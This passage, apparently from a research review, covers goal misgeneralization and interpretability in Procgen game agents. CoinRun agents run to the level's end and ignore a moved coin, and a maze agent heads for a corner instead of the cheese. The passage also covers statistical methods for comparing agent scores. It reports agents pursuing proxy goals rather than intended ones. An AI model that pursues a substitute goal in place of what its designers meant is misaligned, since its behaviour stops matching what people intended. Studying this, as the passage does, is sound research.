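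It is unclear whether CoinRun meets this condition, although Shah and colleagues list the game as an example. An agent that has always found the coin at the far right may never have learned to turn back for one it has jumped over. If so, it misses the coin partly because it lacks the skill to fetch it. The experiment with 2 per cent of the coins moved doesn't settle this, because those agents saw moved coins during their main training. A more informative test would be to train an already trained agent briefly on moved coins and see whether it learns to fetch them much faster than a new agent does.

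### What a permeable wall revealed

Even if the agent has a goal, its behaviour in ordinary levels doesn't show what that goal is. The coin always lay next to a tall wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have been heading for the wall instead of moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

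The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally have been, so an agent maximizing this estimate would have stopped there. In a separate test on 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to its beginning or middle, and a visible coin made no significant difference.

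Walking through the wall is strong evidence that the wall was not the agent's target, but it doesn't distinguish a habit of moving right from a goal of getting as far right as possible, since both predict it. Levels where the agent must first go left to get around an obstacle would tell them apart. An agent with only the habit would press against the obstacle, while one with the goal would go around it. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end on the left, would show whether the agent looks for the end of the level.

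The Maze agents already pass something like the detour test. The path to the upper right corner of a random maze often leads away from it first, so an agent that only pressed up and right would soon be stuck in a dead end. These agents reached the corner, so "goes to the upper right corner" is a more useful description of them than any simple habit. The 2021 post had grouped Maze with CoinRun as cases where the agent learns a simple pattern of actions, and adamShimi objected that finding a corner seemed much more complex than always moving right. The 2022 paper classifies them separately, with a direction as the substitute in CoinRun and a location in Maze.

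Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the paper that introduced Procgen, accepted describing agents in terms of goals. In a comment under the post by jbkjr and Langosco, he wrote that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, not the coin. He criticized a follow-up in which they examined a network that he and colleagues had published with *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). On ordinary levels, this network's value estimate had appeared to respond positively to the coin. When the coin was moved, the estimate generally didn't, and the agent ignored the coin as the others had.

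Hilton pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the original's grey squares in the top left corner of the screen. The network therefore faced two changes at once, and either could have affected its response to the coin. He noted that weights were also available for a model trained on the Procgen version, which would allow a cleaner comparison. His point doesn't affect the main result, because Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the Procgen version.

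### A tie between two solutions

In the CoinRun and fixed-cheese experiments, an equally skilled agent with the intended solution would have scored the same as the trained agents on the training levels. These networks could also learn the intended solution, since some agents learned to fetch moved coins. It is less clear whether those agents would match the others exactly on ordinary levels. adamShimi noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins rose, so learning to find the coin may have made them slightly less skilled.

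Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour from all ten seeds, so these results don't show that different training runs learn different solutions. But ten matching runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only alternatives that occur in more than about 26 per cent of runs. A minority of CoinRun agents that go for the coin after ordinary training could therefore have been missed. The replication by Shah and colleagues doesn't rule this out either, because it reports rewards averaged over ten seeds, and one unusual agent would have shifted that average only slightly.

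## What has been found inside trained Procgen agents?

When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its network may have failed to detect the coin, or it may have detected the coin but not used that information to choose the agent's route. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to examine the network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute from each image, and then change some of them to see whether the agent plays differently.

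In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues examined the inside of a network trained on CoinRun, and Mini and colleagues did the same for Maze. Each group concentrated on a single trained network, so the results don't necessarily apply to other networks with the same score.

### Dividing up a value estimate

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun. They simplified the IMPALA network from 12 convolutional layers to five. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responds at each position. With fewer layers, the channels that respond to objects were concentrated in the third layer, which made them easier to find.

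The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the critic's value estimate amounts to the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay. Attribution divides this estimate among the activations in one layer. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the rate at which the estimate rises as that activation increases, but the results may not sum to the estimate. Suppose the estimate F is the product of two activations, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, so F = 6. F rises at a rate of 3 as a₁ increases and 2 as a₂ increases. The method therefore assigns 6 to each activation, for a total of 12.

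Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which avoids this by raising all the activations together from zero to their actual values and averaging the rates along the way:

share of aᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(α·a) dα

In the example, the average rates are 1.5 and 1, so each activation gets a share of 3, and the total is 6. The shares always add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero.

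One image produces a share for every channel at every position, which is too many numbers to read. Hilton and colleagues therefore collected the shares from a few thousand images in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Shares can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before applying non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates M as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a "feature", a mixture of channels that tend to contribute together, and W records how much each feature contributes at each position.

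Most features were close to a single channel. The researchers named each feature by looking at the parts of images where it responded most strongly. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

The features helped explain some of the critic's mistakes. At one point, its estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape for a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

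Some shares had an unexpected sign, with an obstacle raising the estimate at one position and lowering it at the next. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens when two things usually appear together, as a coin and a long wall do at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, one network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would give the same estimates on every ordinary level, although the wall raises the estimate in one and lowers it in the other. If the coin appeared without the wall, the first network's estimate would rise by 1 point and the second's by 3.

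### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove one feature at a time. If v is the feature's mixture of channels, written as a column of numbers, the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / (vᵀ·v)

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers built P into the weights of the next layer. Because the features were close to single channels, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel. They did not retrain the agent afterwards.

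They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused each failure. The table gives failures as a percentage of all levels.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
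| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common without making other failures more common. This shows that the agent relied on the feature to avoid buzzsaws, and it is much stronger evidence than a picture of where the feature responds. The other edit increased deaths from enemies moving left, as intended, but also from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

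Removing the feature increased the agent's buzzsaw failures by 12.39 percentage points, about 39 per cent of the 31.83-point increase caused by making buzzsaws invisible to the original agent. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but could not raise this share above about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

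Even a single agent can therefore contain several solutions to one part of a game. This makes agents harder to compare, because two agents may contain the same detectors but rely on them to different degrees. Removing the same detector might then greatly impair one agent and barely affect the other.

### Are features easier to interpret after training on more levels?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops interpretable features for some aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough in training. CoinRun's generator varies how objects are arranged, and the interpretable features in their main agent detected objects. The game has few visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the researchers had more trouble interpreting the earlier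 and later layers.

The argument for the "only if" part is that an agent with little variety in its training can succeed using features that work only on its training levels. The "if" part is weaker, since variety won't produce a feature that is useless for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained 14 agents, two for each of seven numbers of training levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's eight features was interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and affected the value estimate in a way that made sense. The table shows both agents' success rates and summarizes the four ratings for each number of levels.

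| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on unseen levels (%) | Interpretable features, average (%) | Range of ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96, 99.97 | 61.81, 64.13 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 99.82, 99.86 | 66.95, 67.64 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 99.67, 99.70 | 74.93, 73.46 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 99.65, 99.46 | 89.87, 90.36 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 99.47, 99.39 | 97.53, 97.44 | 68 | 54–90 |
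| 30,000 | 99.55, 99.50 | 98.66, 98.89 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.57, 99.37 | 99.25, 99.35 | 84 | 70–96 |

All 14 agents solved over 99 per cent of their training levels, and those trained on only 100 levels did slightly better than the rest. The training scores did not reveal the large differences in the agents' features or in their performance on unseen levels.

The upward trend in the ratings is clear, but individual ratings are unreliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. On average, the two researchers' ratings of the same agent differed by 17 percentage points, while a single researcher's ratings of the two agents trained on the same number of levels differed by 14. The experiment therefore can't show whether retraining an agent on the same number of levels changes how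 interpretable it is.

Hilton and colleagues describe the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". The raters could sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels because its value estimate rose smoothly through a level. The researchers also stopped rating features once they thought the trend was clear, which may have biased the result.

The scoring rule may also explain part of the connection with generalization. Features that responded to the background lowered an agent's score, and relying on the background is one reason agents fail on unseen levels. A rating based only on whether people could predict a feature's response would be more independent of generalization.

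Another result suggests that the hypothesis needs refinement. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images from scratch that would strongly activate a chosen unit, a standard technique for image classifiers. For CoinRun, this produced only featureless clouds of colour. Retraining the agent on a more visually varied version of the game, with randomly generated characters and objects, didn't help. The researchers suspect that CoinRun requires so little visual ability that an agent can still rely on small patterns of pixels.

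### How one maze agent chose between the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents in mazes with cheese near the top right corner. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The region where the cheese could appear varied by agent, from a single square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 by 5 agent, whose network has 3.5 million parameters.

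This agent was tested in 5,239 mazes with cheese outside the 5 by 5 region. The test included only mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

To see whether the layout of the maze could explain these choices, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the distance along the path from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The regression predicted the outcome correctly for 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always guessing that the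 agent would reach the cheese was correct for 71.4 per cent, so the regression eliminated a little over a third of that guess's errors.

The influence of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is surprising, because only the path length affects how quickly the agent can reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent even when a wall is in the way. The evidence for this influence is weaker than for the other two distances, because the straight-line and path distances have a correlation of 0.886 and leaving out the straight-line distance reduces the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent.

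These results fit an agent that responds to both the cheese and the corner, with the relative influence of each depending on the maze. A description that mentions only one of them would be inadequate.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that were most active at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

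Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most probable action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice largely through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

A broader test gave a less clear result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from a random maze changed the probabilities by 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.88 per cent when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly selected channels, the corresponding changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The researchers call the results somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely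 accurate. However, the average may hide important effects because the agent has no real choice at most squares.

### Redirecting the mouse

If these channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, changing them should send the mouse elsewhere. Mini and colleagues tested this in channel 55, one of the 11, by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

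To measure how well the method worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They then calculated the probability that the mouse would take the direct path from the start to the target, adjusted for the length of the path. For a path of t steps, the score is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

where p₁ is the probability of taking the correct first step, and so on. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels.

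These scores can give too favourable an impression because they describe a typical step rather than the whole path. If the mouse had a 0.695 probability of taking each step correctly, it would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 2.6 per cent of the time. It could still reach the target after a wrong turn, but the score doesn't count that.

The edits were less effective at redirecting the mouse to squares far from the path to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored them altogether. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have ways of responding to cheese besides the 11 channels. The CoinRun agent similarly had more than one way to detect buzzsaws.

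Mini and colleagues also tried changing the whole layer. They recorded its activations with and without cheese in the same maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it during play made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top right corner by changing the maze so that its path extended further up. Adding this vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

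In several mazes, subtracting the cheese vector changed the agent's behaviour in the same way as hiding the cheese. This suggests that the edit blocks information about the cheese and leaves any general tendency to seek cheese unchanged. It also explains why a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. But in at least one maze, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese had different effects, so the explanation is incomplete.

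### Channels that push the mouse up or right

The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the same network closer to its output. It compares two mazes that differ in a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes, and further tests suggested that high activity in this channel meant "go up".

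The author next selected decision squares where channel 121 was highly active. When the cheese was in the region used for training, both the mouse's most likely route and the path to the cheese led up almost every time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely route still led up in 95 per cent of mazes, but the path to the cheese did so in only 39 per cent. The last layers apparently responded to the channel the same way in both cases, though in the second its signal often pointed to the corner.

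To test whether the channel caused these moves, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, up from 40 per cent without the edit. The edit helped in 157 mazes and hurt in 35. Repeating the test with cheese in the top left corner would be a useful check, because going up usually helps there and the same edit should make the mouse do worse.

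Channel 73 played a similar role for going right, and several other channels seemed to favour particular directions. The post suggests that many components each push the mouse in some direction and that the final layers add up these pushes. This fits Mini and colleagues' finding that the cheese and the corner both influence the mouse, but it doesn't explain why some components point to the corner. The author suggests that the agent first learned to go to the corner and never completely lost this habit as it learned about cheese, but calls this a wild guess.

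### One network, one recipe or every good player

All the results from editing the maze agent concern one checkpoint, the weights saved at one moment of one training run. A claim about a single checkpoint can be well supported without other runs. For example, Mini and colleagues directly tested the claim that channel 55 helps this agent find cheese.

A broader claim might concern a training recipe, which includes the algorithm, network design, levels and amount of training. An example would be that PPO agents trained with cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares usually develop channels that track it. Channel numbering is arbitrary, so researchers would have to search each new network for channels that do the same job. Testing the claim requires several runs of the same recipe, since retrained maze agents can respond very differently to new objects, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

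The available studies provide little of this evidence.

| Finding | Networks examined | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature blinds a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws | 1 | 1 |
| CoinRun agents trained on more levels have more interpretable features | 14 | 2 |
| Eleven channels track the cheese (Mini and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Distances in the maze predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese (Mini and colleagues) | 13 | 1 |
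| Channel 121 makes the mouse go up (*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*) | 1 | 1 |

Mini and colleagues checked only one part of the maze work on other networks, the finding about distances. They fitted the same regression to the 13 agents trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. All 13 agents were less likely to reach the cheese when the path to it was longer or when it was further from the corner. The effect of its straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent. A greater distance made nine agents less likely to reach the cheese, had no effect on three and made one slightly more likely to reach it. Because each agent had a different training region, the experiment can't separate the effect of the region from that of the training seed.

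In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also examined a single maze-trained network. They found that it had features for walls and paths and tended to move towards the top right corner. Their results add evidence about a training recipe only if their network came from a separate training run.

A training recipe is easier to study with measurements that don't depend on matching individual channels. Garcin and colleagues used one such measurement, mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They applied it across all sixteen Procgen games to agents trained with PPO and two related algorithms. When PPO's actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's features carried 23 per cent more information than a shared network's features about which action the agent had taken between two images,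 and the critic's features carried 48 per cent less. All three algorithms showed the same kind of specialization. This is good evidence about what separating the networks usually does, though an average could easily hide an unusual run.

Their work also shows why it is important to distinguish how a network processes images from which images it receives. After the actor and critic stopped sharing weights, the actor's features carried 37 per cent more information about future reward, but the fraction of the available information that the actor extracted had not changed significantly. Garcin and colleagues concluded that the critic was still influencing which images the agent collected, and that these images contained more information about reward.

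*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* doesn't make this separation when it compares five kinds of CoinRun agent. It judges how well each agent represents the game by training a separate network to compress and reconstruct images the agent encountered. That network's results depend on which images the agent collected and can't show how the agent's own network processes them. The study also maps which image regions affect each agent's decisions, and these maps do come from the agents themselves. But each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, and the results include no repeated runs. In Hilton and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on 100 levels still failed on more than a third of unseen ones. The reported differences between ordinary agents and curious ones, which get extra reward for encountering unfamiliar situations, may therefore not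 hold for agents that play CoinRun well.

The broadest claims are about every agent that plays a game well. The rules of the game can sometimes establish such a claim, but examining a few networks can't. In CoinRun, buzzsaws are deadly and their positions vary between levels, so an agent that finishes 99 per cent of unseen levels must have some way of responding to them. The rules don't determine whether it uses one channel or ten, or where in the network those channels are.

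A direct next step for the maze agent would be to train ten more networks with cheese in the same 5 by 5 region, changing only the training seed, then search each one for cheese-tracking channels and repeat the replacement tests. Langosco and colleagues needed roughly 30 hours to train a similar maze agent, so ten runs would take about two weeks on one graphics processor. Even if all ten networks had such channels, a minority of further runs could still produce networks without them. The ten matching CoinRun agents left the same possibility open.

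## When are two Procgen scores really equal?

A Procgen score is an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of episodes, levels and training runs. Suppose two CoinRun agents each reach the coin in 80 per cent of all possible levels. If each plays 100 random levels, its average return has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the two averages will differ by half a point or more about 40 per cent of the time. Two agents of unequal skill can also get the same score by luck.

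Playing more episodes reduces this error for two trained agents. It helps much less when comparing two training methods, because retraining with either method would produce a different agent. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons between equally good training methods. They calculated 95 per cent intervals that allowed for the choice of test images but not for differences between runs. When runs varied a lot, these intervals contained the true difference only about half the time, and averaging over more runs didn't improve them.

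### Too few training runs

Papers on deep reinforcement learning commonly report three to ten runs per game, and Cobbe and colleagues average three for their results on the standard 500 training levels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly picked a few runs at random to see what a smaller study would have reported. The median score across games, the usual summary on that benchmark, would have needed 50 to 100 runs to stabilise. Even with 100 runs, the medians from two different sets of runs of the same method could still differ by 20 per cent.

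They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the normalized scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here is a made-up example with two games and four runs per game:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Method B | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

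One of method B's runs failed completely. This lowers the mean but not the interquartile mean, which excludes the two lowest of the eight scores.

Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws four scores at random from the four available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Method B's failed run affects the result only if the program draws it at least three times. This happens in about 5 per cent of cases, which is often enough to lower the bottom of the interval to about 0.39. Method A's interval can't go below 0.45, so the intervals show a difference between the methods that isn't visible in the interquartile means.

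Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with very few runs. Knopov and Shvai explain that the bootstrap underestimates the variance of an average of n runs by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so with three runs it misses a third of the variance. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals worked well with about ten or more runs.

It is debatable whether Procgen needs the interquartile mean. Mohanty and colleagues ranked the competition entries by the ordinary mean, reasoning that every game has a clear maximum score and a few games were unlikely to dominate. Their argument depends on normalizing scores between a fixed minimum and maximum. Many papers instead divide by a baseline agent's score, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games can then dominate the mean. The 40.8 per cent average improvement that Liu and colleagues report is calculated this way, as is their 24.2 per cent improvement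 on the training levels. BossFight, one of the sixteen games, accounts for about 6 of those 24.2 percentage points because its return rose from 5.11 to 10.13.

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed published Procgen results with ten runs per game, estimating how often one method would beat another on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC, which chooses image distortions automatically during training, had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating PLR, which selects levels to replay. A figure near 50 per cent doesn't show that two methods are equivalent, because two methods that each win easily on half the games would get 50 per cent, just as two identical methods would.

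### When a test finds no difference

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data would be surprising if two methods were equally good. With few runs, hardly any result would be surprising, so the test often misses a real difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) notes that researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. A test can only rule out differences that are large enough to matter.

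An equivalence test does this by reversing the starting assumption. The researcher chooses a margin δ and begins by assuming that the methods differ by at least that much. One test tries to reject the possibility that A is better by δ or more, and a second tries to reject the possibility that it is worse by δ or more. If both succeed at the 5 per cent level, the researcher can call the methods equivalent within δ. This is the same as checking that the whole of the 90 per cent confidence interval

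(mean of A − mean of B) ± t · √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

lies between −δ and δ. Here s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs, and t is a constant that depends mainly on n.

For example, suppose two methods have average CoinRun returns of 8.1 and 8.0 over five runs each, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. If the margin is 0.5, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.57. It contains zero, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference, but it also extends past 0.5, so the methods may differ by more than the margin. With ten runs each and the same averages and spread, the interval would run from −0.21 to 0.41, which is within the margin, and the methods would count as equivalent.

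*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares robot control policies, counts two policies as equivalent if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and different if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Under this rule, two policies are equivalent if the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and the margin is 0.5, although the difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

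The margin should be the smallest difference that matters for the purpose at hand, and Lakens recommends fixing it in advance. Choosing it afterwards would allow almost any two methods to pass. A small margin is expensive. For two methods that are in fact equally good, Knopov and Shvai give the approximate number of runs per method needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing as

n ≈ 17 · (s/δ)²

They also provide a correction for small samples. In one of their own studies, s was 0.8 times the margin and each method had two runs. Even if the methods were identical, the study had about a 3 per cent chance of showing equivalence. With the correction, it would have needed 12 runs per method.

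The CoinRun example has the same ratio of s to δ, so it also needs 12 runs per method. Cobbe and colleagues reported three hours per easy run, so the 24 runs would take three days for one game. Halving the margin to 0.25 raises this to 45 runs per method, which would take about 11 days in total.

Even these figures can be too low, because a small pilot study may miss rare bad runs and underestimate s. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. A minority were much worse than the rest. When they used five pilot runs per method to choose the size of the main experiment, the main experiment passed only 60 to 66 per cent of the time instead of 80.

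Two particular trained agents can be compared by sampling episodes, which take far less compute than training runs. If both agents reach the coin 80 per cent of the time, running about 6,850 episodes with each gives an 80 per cent chance of showing that their mean returns differ by less than 0.2 points.

### The same average from different levels

Even a precise average doesn't show where an agent fails. In a made-up example, four CoinRun agents, in two pairs, each play the same 1,000 levels once, and all four average a return of 8.

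| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents reach the coin | 780 | 620 |
| Only agent A reaches it | 20 | 180 |
| Only agent B reaches it | 20 | 180 |
| Neither reaches it | 180 | 20 |
| 90% interval for the difference in return | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

The agents in the first pair nearly always succeed and fail on the same levels, while those in the second pair get different results on 360 levels. Looking at those levels could reveal why. For instance, agent A might fail mostly at wide chasms and agent B mostly at saws.

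The level-by-level results also make the comparison of averages more precise when agents fail on the same levels, because a level's difficulty then affects both scores equally. With a margin of 0.2, the first pair passes the equivalence test and the result for the second is inconclusive. *When One Step Is Enough* matches its robot trials in the same way and sets a margin of three percentage points for success rates.

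Some disagreement between agents is due to chance. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on every level would, on average, get a different result on 32 per cent of levels if it played them all again. The second pair's 36 per cent disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned different things. A researcher can test this by running both agents on each level several times and checking whether results differ more between the agents than between runs of the same agent.

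An average can even be a score an agent hardly ever gets. A CoinRun agent with an average return of 8 scores either 0 or 10 in each episode, never 8. For *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents for each combination of method and Atari game and recorded 100 scores from each agent. In Q*bert, agents trained with a method called A2C averaged about 2,425 but tended to score well above or well below that, and scores near the average were among the rarest. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which requires more play but no more training.

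The way a program collects episodes can also bias the average. Suppose one copy of the game always runs a level that the agent finishes in 100 steps, and another always runs a level where it dies after 20. If each copy runs for 1,000 steps, the program records 10 successes and 50 deaths. With a reward of 10 for a success and 0 for a death, the average return is 1.67, although the agent finishes one of the two levels. Liu and colleagues avoid this bias by counting one episode per level.

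### Sampled and greedy actions

Liu and colleagues can use one episode per level because their agents always choose the most probable action, which is called greedy, or argmax, evaluation. Procgen's levels are deterministic, so a greedy agent without memory gets the same result every time it plays a level. Agents can also be evaluated by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities, as PPO does in training.

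Keshari tested how much this choice matters on eight games. For each game, he used PPO to train six agents on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps each. Three agents used the usual IMPALA network, and three used a variant that combines image features at several scales. He then tested every final checkpoint with both action rules on unseen levels, using 384 episodes per rule. On the same levels, he measured the random floor, which is the average return from choosing actions uniformly at random.

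The table gives the average for each game. "Unclear" means the agents did not differ significantly from the floor after correcting for testing eight games at once.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Sampled against floor | Greedy | Greedy against floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | above | 17.89 | above |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | above | 25.79 | above |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | unclear | 3.19 | unclear |
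| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | above | 3.57 | unclear |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | above | 0.60 | below |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | above | 0.82 | above |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | unclear | 2.28 | unclear |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | unclear | 0.45 | below |

In Miner, the same networks scored about five times as high as random play when they sampled their actions, but half as high as random play when they chose actions greedily. All six agents showed this pattern. In FruitBot, all six did better with greedy actions. So no fixed correction can convert between sampled and greedy scores.

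Keshari suggests that greedy agents can get stuck repeating a mistake. If a greedy agent without memory walks into a wall and the screen doesn't change, it keeps pressing the same button until time runs out, while an agent that samples its actions soon tries something else.

Another possible explanation was that several buttons can have the same effect. An agent might put 20 per cent on each of three buttons for going left and 30 per cent on the only button for going up. The greedy rule would then choose up, although left has 60 per cent in total. To test this, Keshari added the probabilities of buttons with the same effect before choosing the top action. The scores didn't recover. Miner's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 and Heist's from 0.45 to 0.08. This counts against the explanation, though he merged only buttons that were equivalent in every state he had sampled.

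Keshari regards sampling as a legitimate way to evaluate an agent because it tests the policy that PPO trained. The greedy rule turns that policy into a different, deterministic one. For agents that learn action values, such as those trained with deep Q-learning, the greedy policy is the trained one. He recommends stating which rule was used.

The rule for choosing actions also affects comparisons between methods. If a new method makes an agent more decisive, its greedy score may rise while its sampled score stays the same. Liu and colleagues used greedy actions throughout, and their ordinary PPO agents averaged only 1.41 on Miner's training levels. Keshari's averaged 1.21 with greedy actions and 7.48 with sampled ones. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because half of Liu and colleagues' levels were hard. Still, testing their agents with sampled actions would show whether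 their improvement depends on the rule.

### Comparing scores with chance

The score of random play helps to interpret small differences between agents. In Heist, the sampled agents' return on unseen levels differed from that of random play by −0.27, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.86 to 0.31. This establishes neither a difference from random play, because the interval includes zero, nor equivalence to it within Keshari's margin of about 0.3 (p = 0.45). Two Heist agents with unseen scores near 3 may therefore match because neither has learned anything that works on new levels.

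The floor also affects the generalization gap. On Heist, the greedy agents scored 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on unseen ones, a gap of 0.71. Both scores are below chance, so the gap is a poor measure of how well the agents' skill carries over to new levels.

However, beating random play is a low standard. Dodgeball's sampled score of 1.09 is clearly above its random-play floor but below the 1.5 that Cobbe and colleagues got by training an agent that couldn't see the screen.

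The results for BigFish and BossFight are unclear partly because the two networks gave different results. In BossFight, the IMPALA agents averaged 0.37 and the multiscale agents 2.35, so the combined average of 1.36 describes neither group well.

These results come from one independent researcher, who used three training seeds per network and eight of the sixteen games. The agents trained for about a third of the usual 25 million steps, without the usual reward scaling. Keshari also wrote his analysis plan after seeing some first results. He extended training to 25 million steps only for StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist. Heist's greedy score on unseen levels remained far below the floor, at 0.92. Miner's training was not extended, so it is unclear whether its large difference would persist or shrink as the agents became more decisive.

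### Unstated choices in published code

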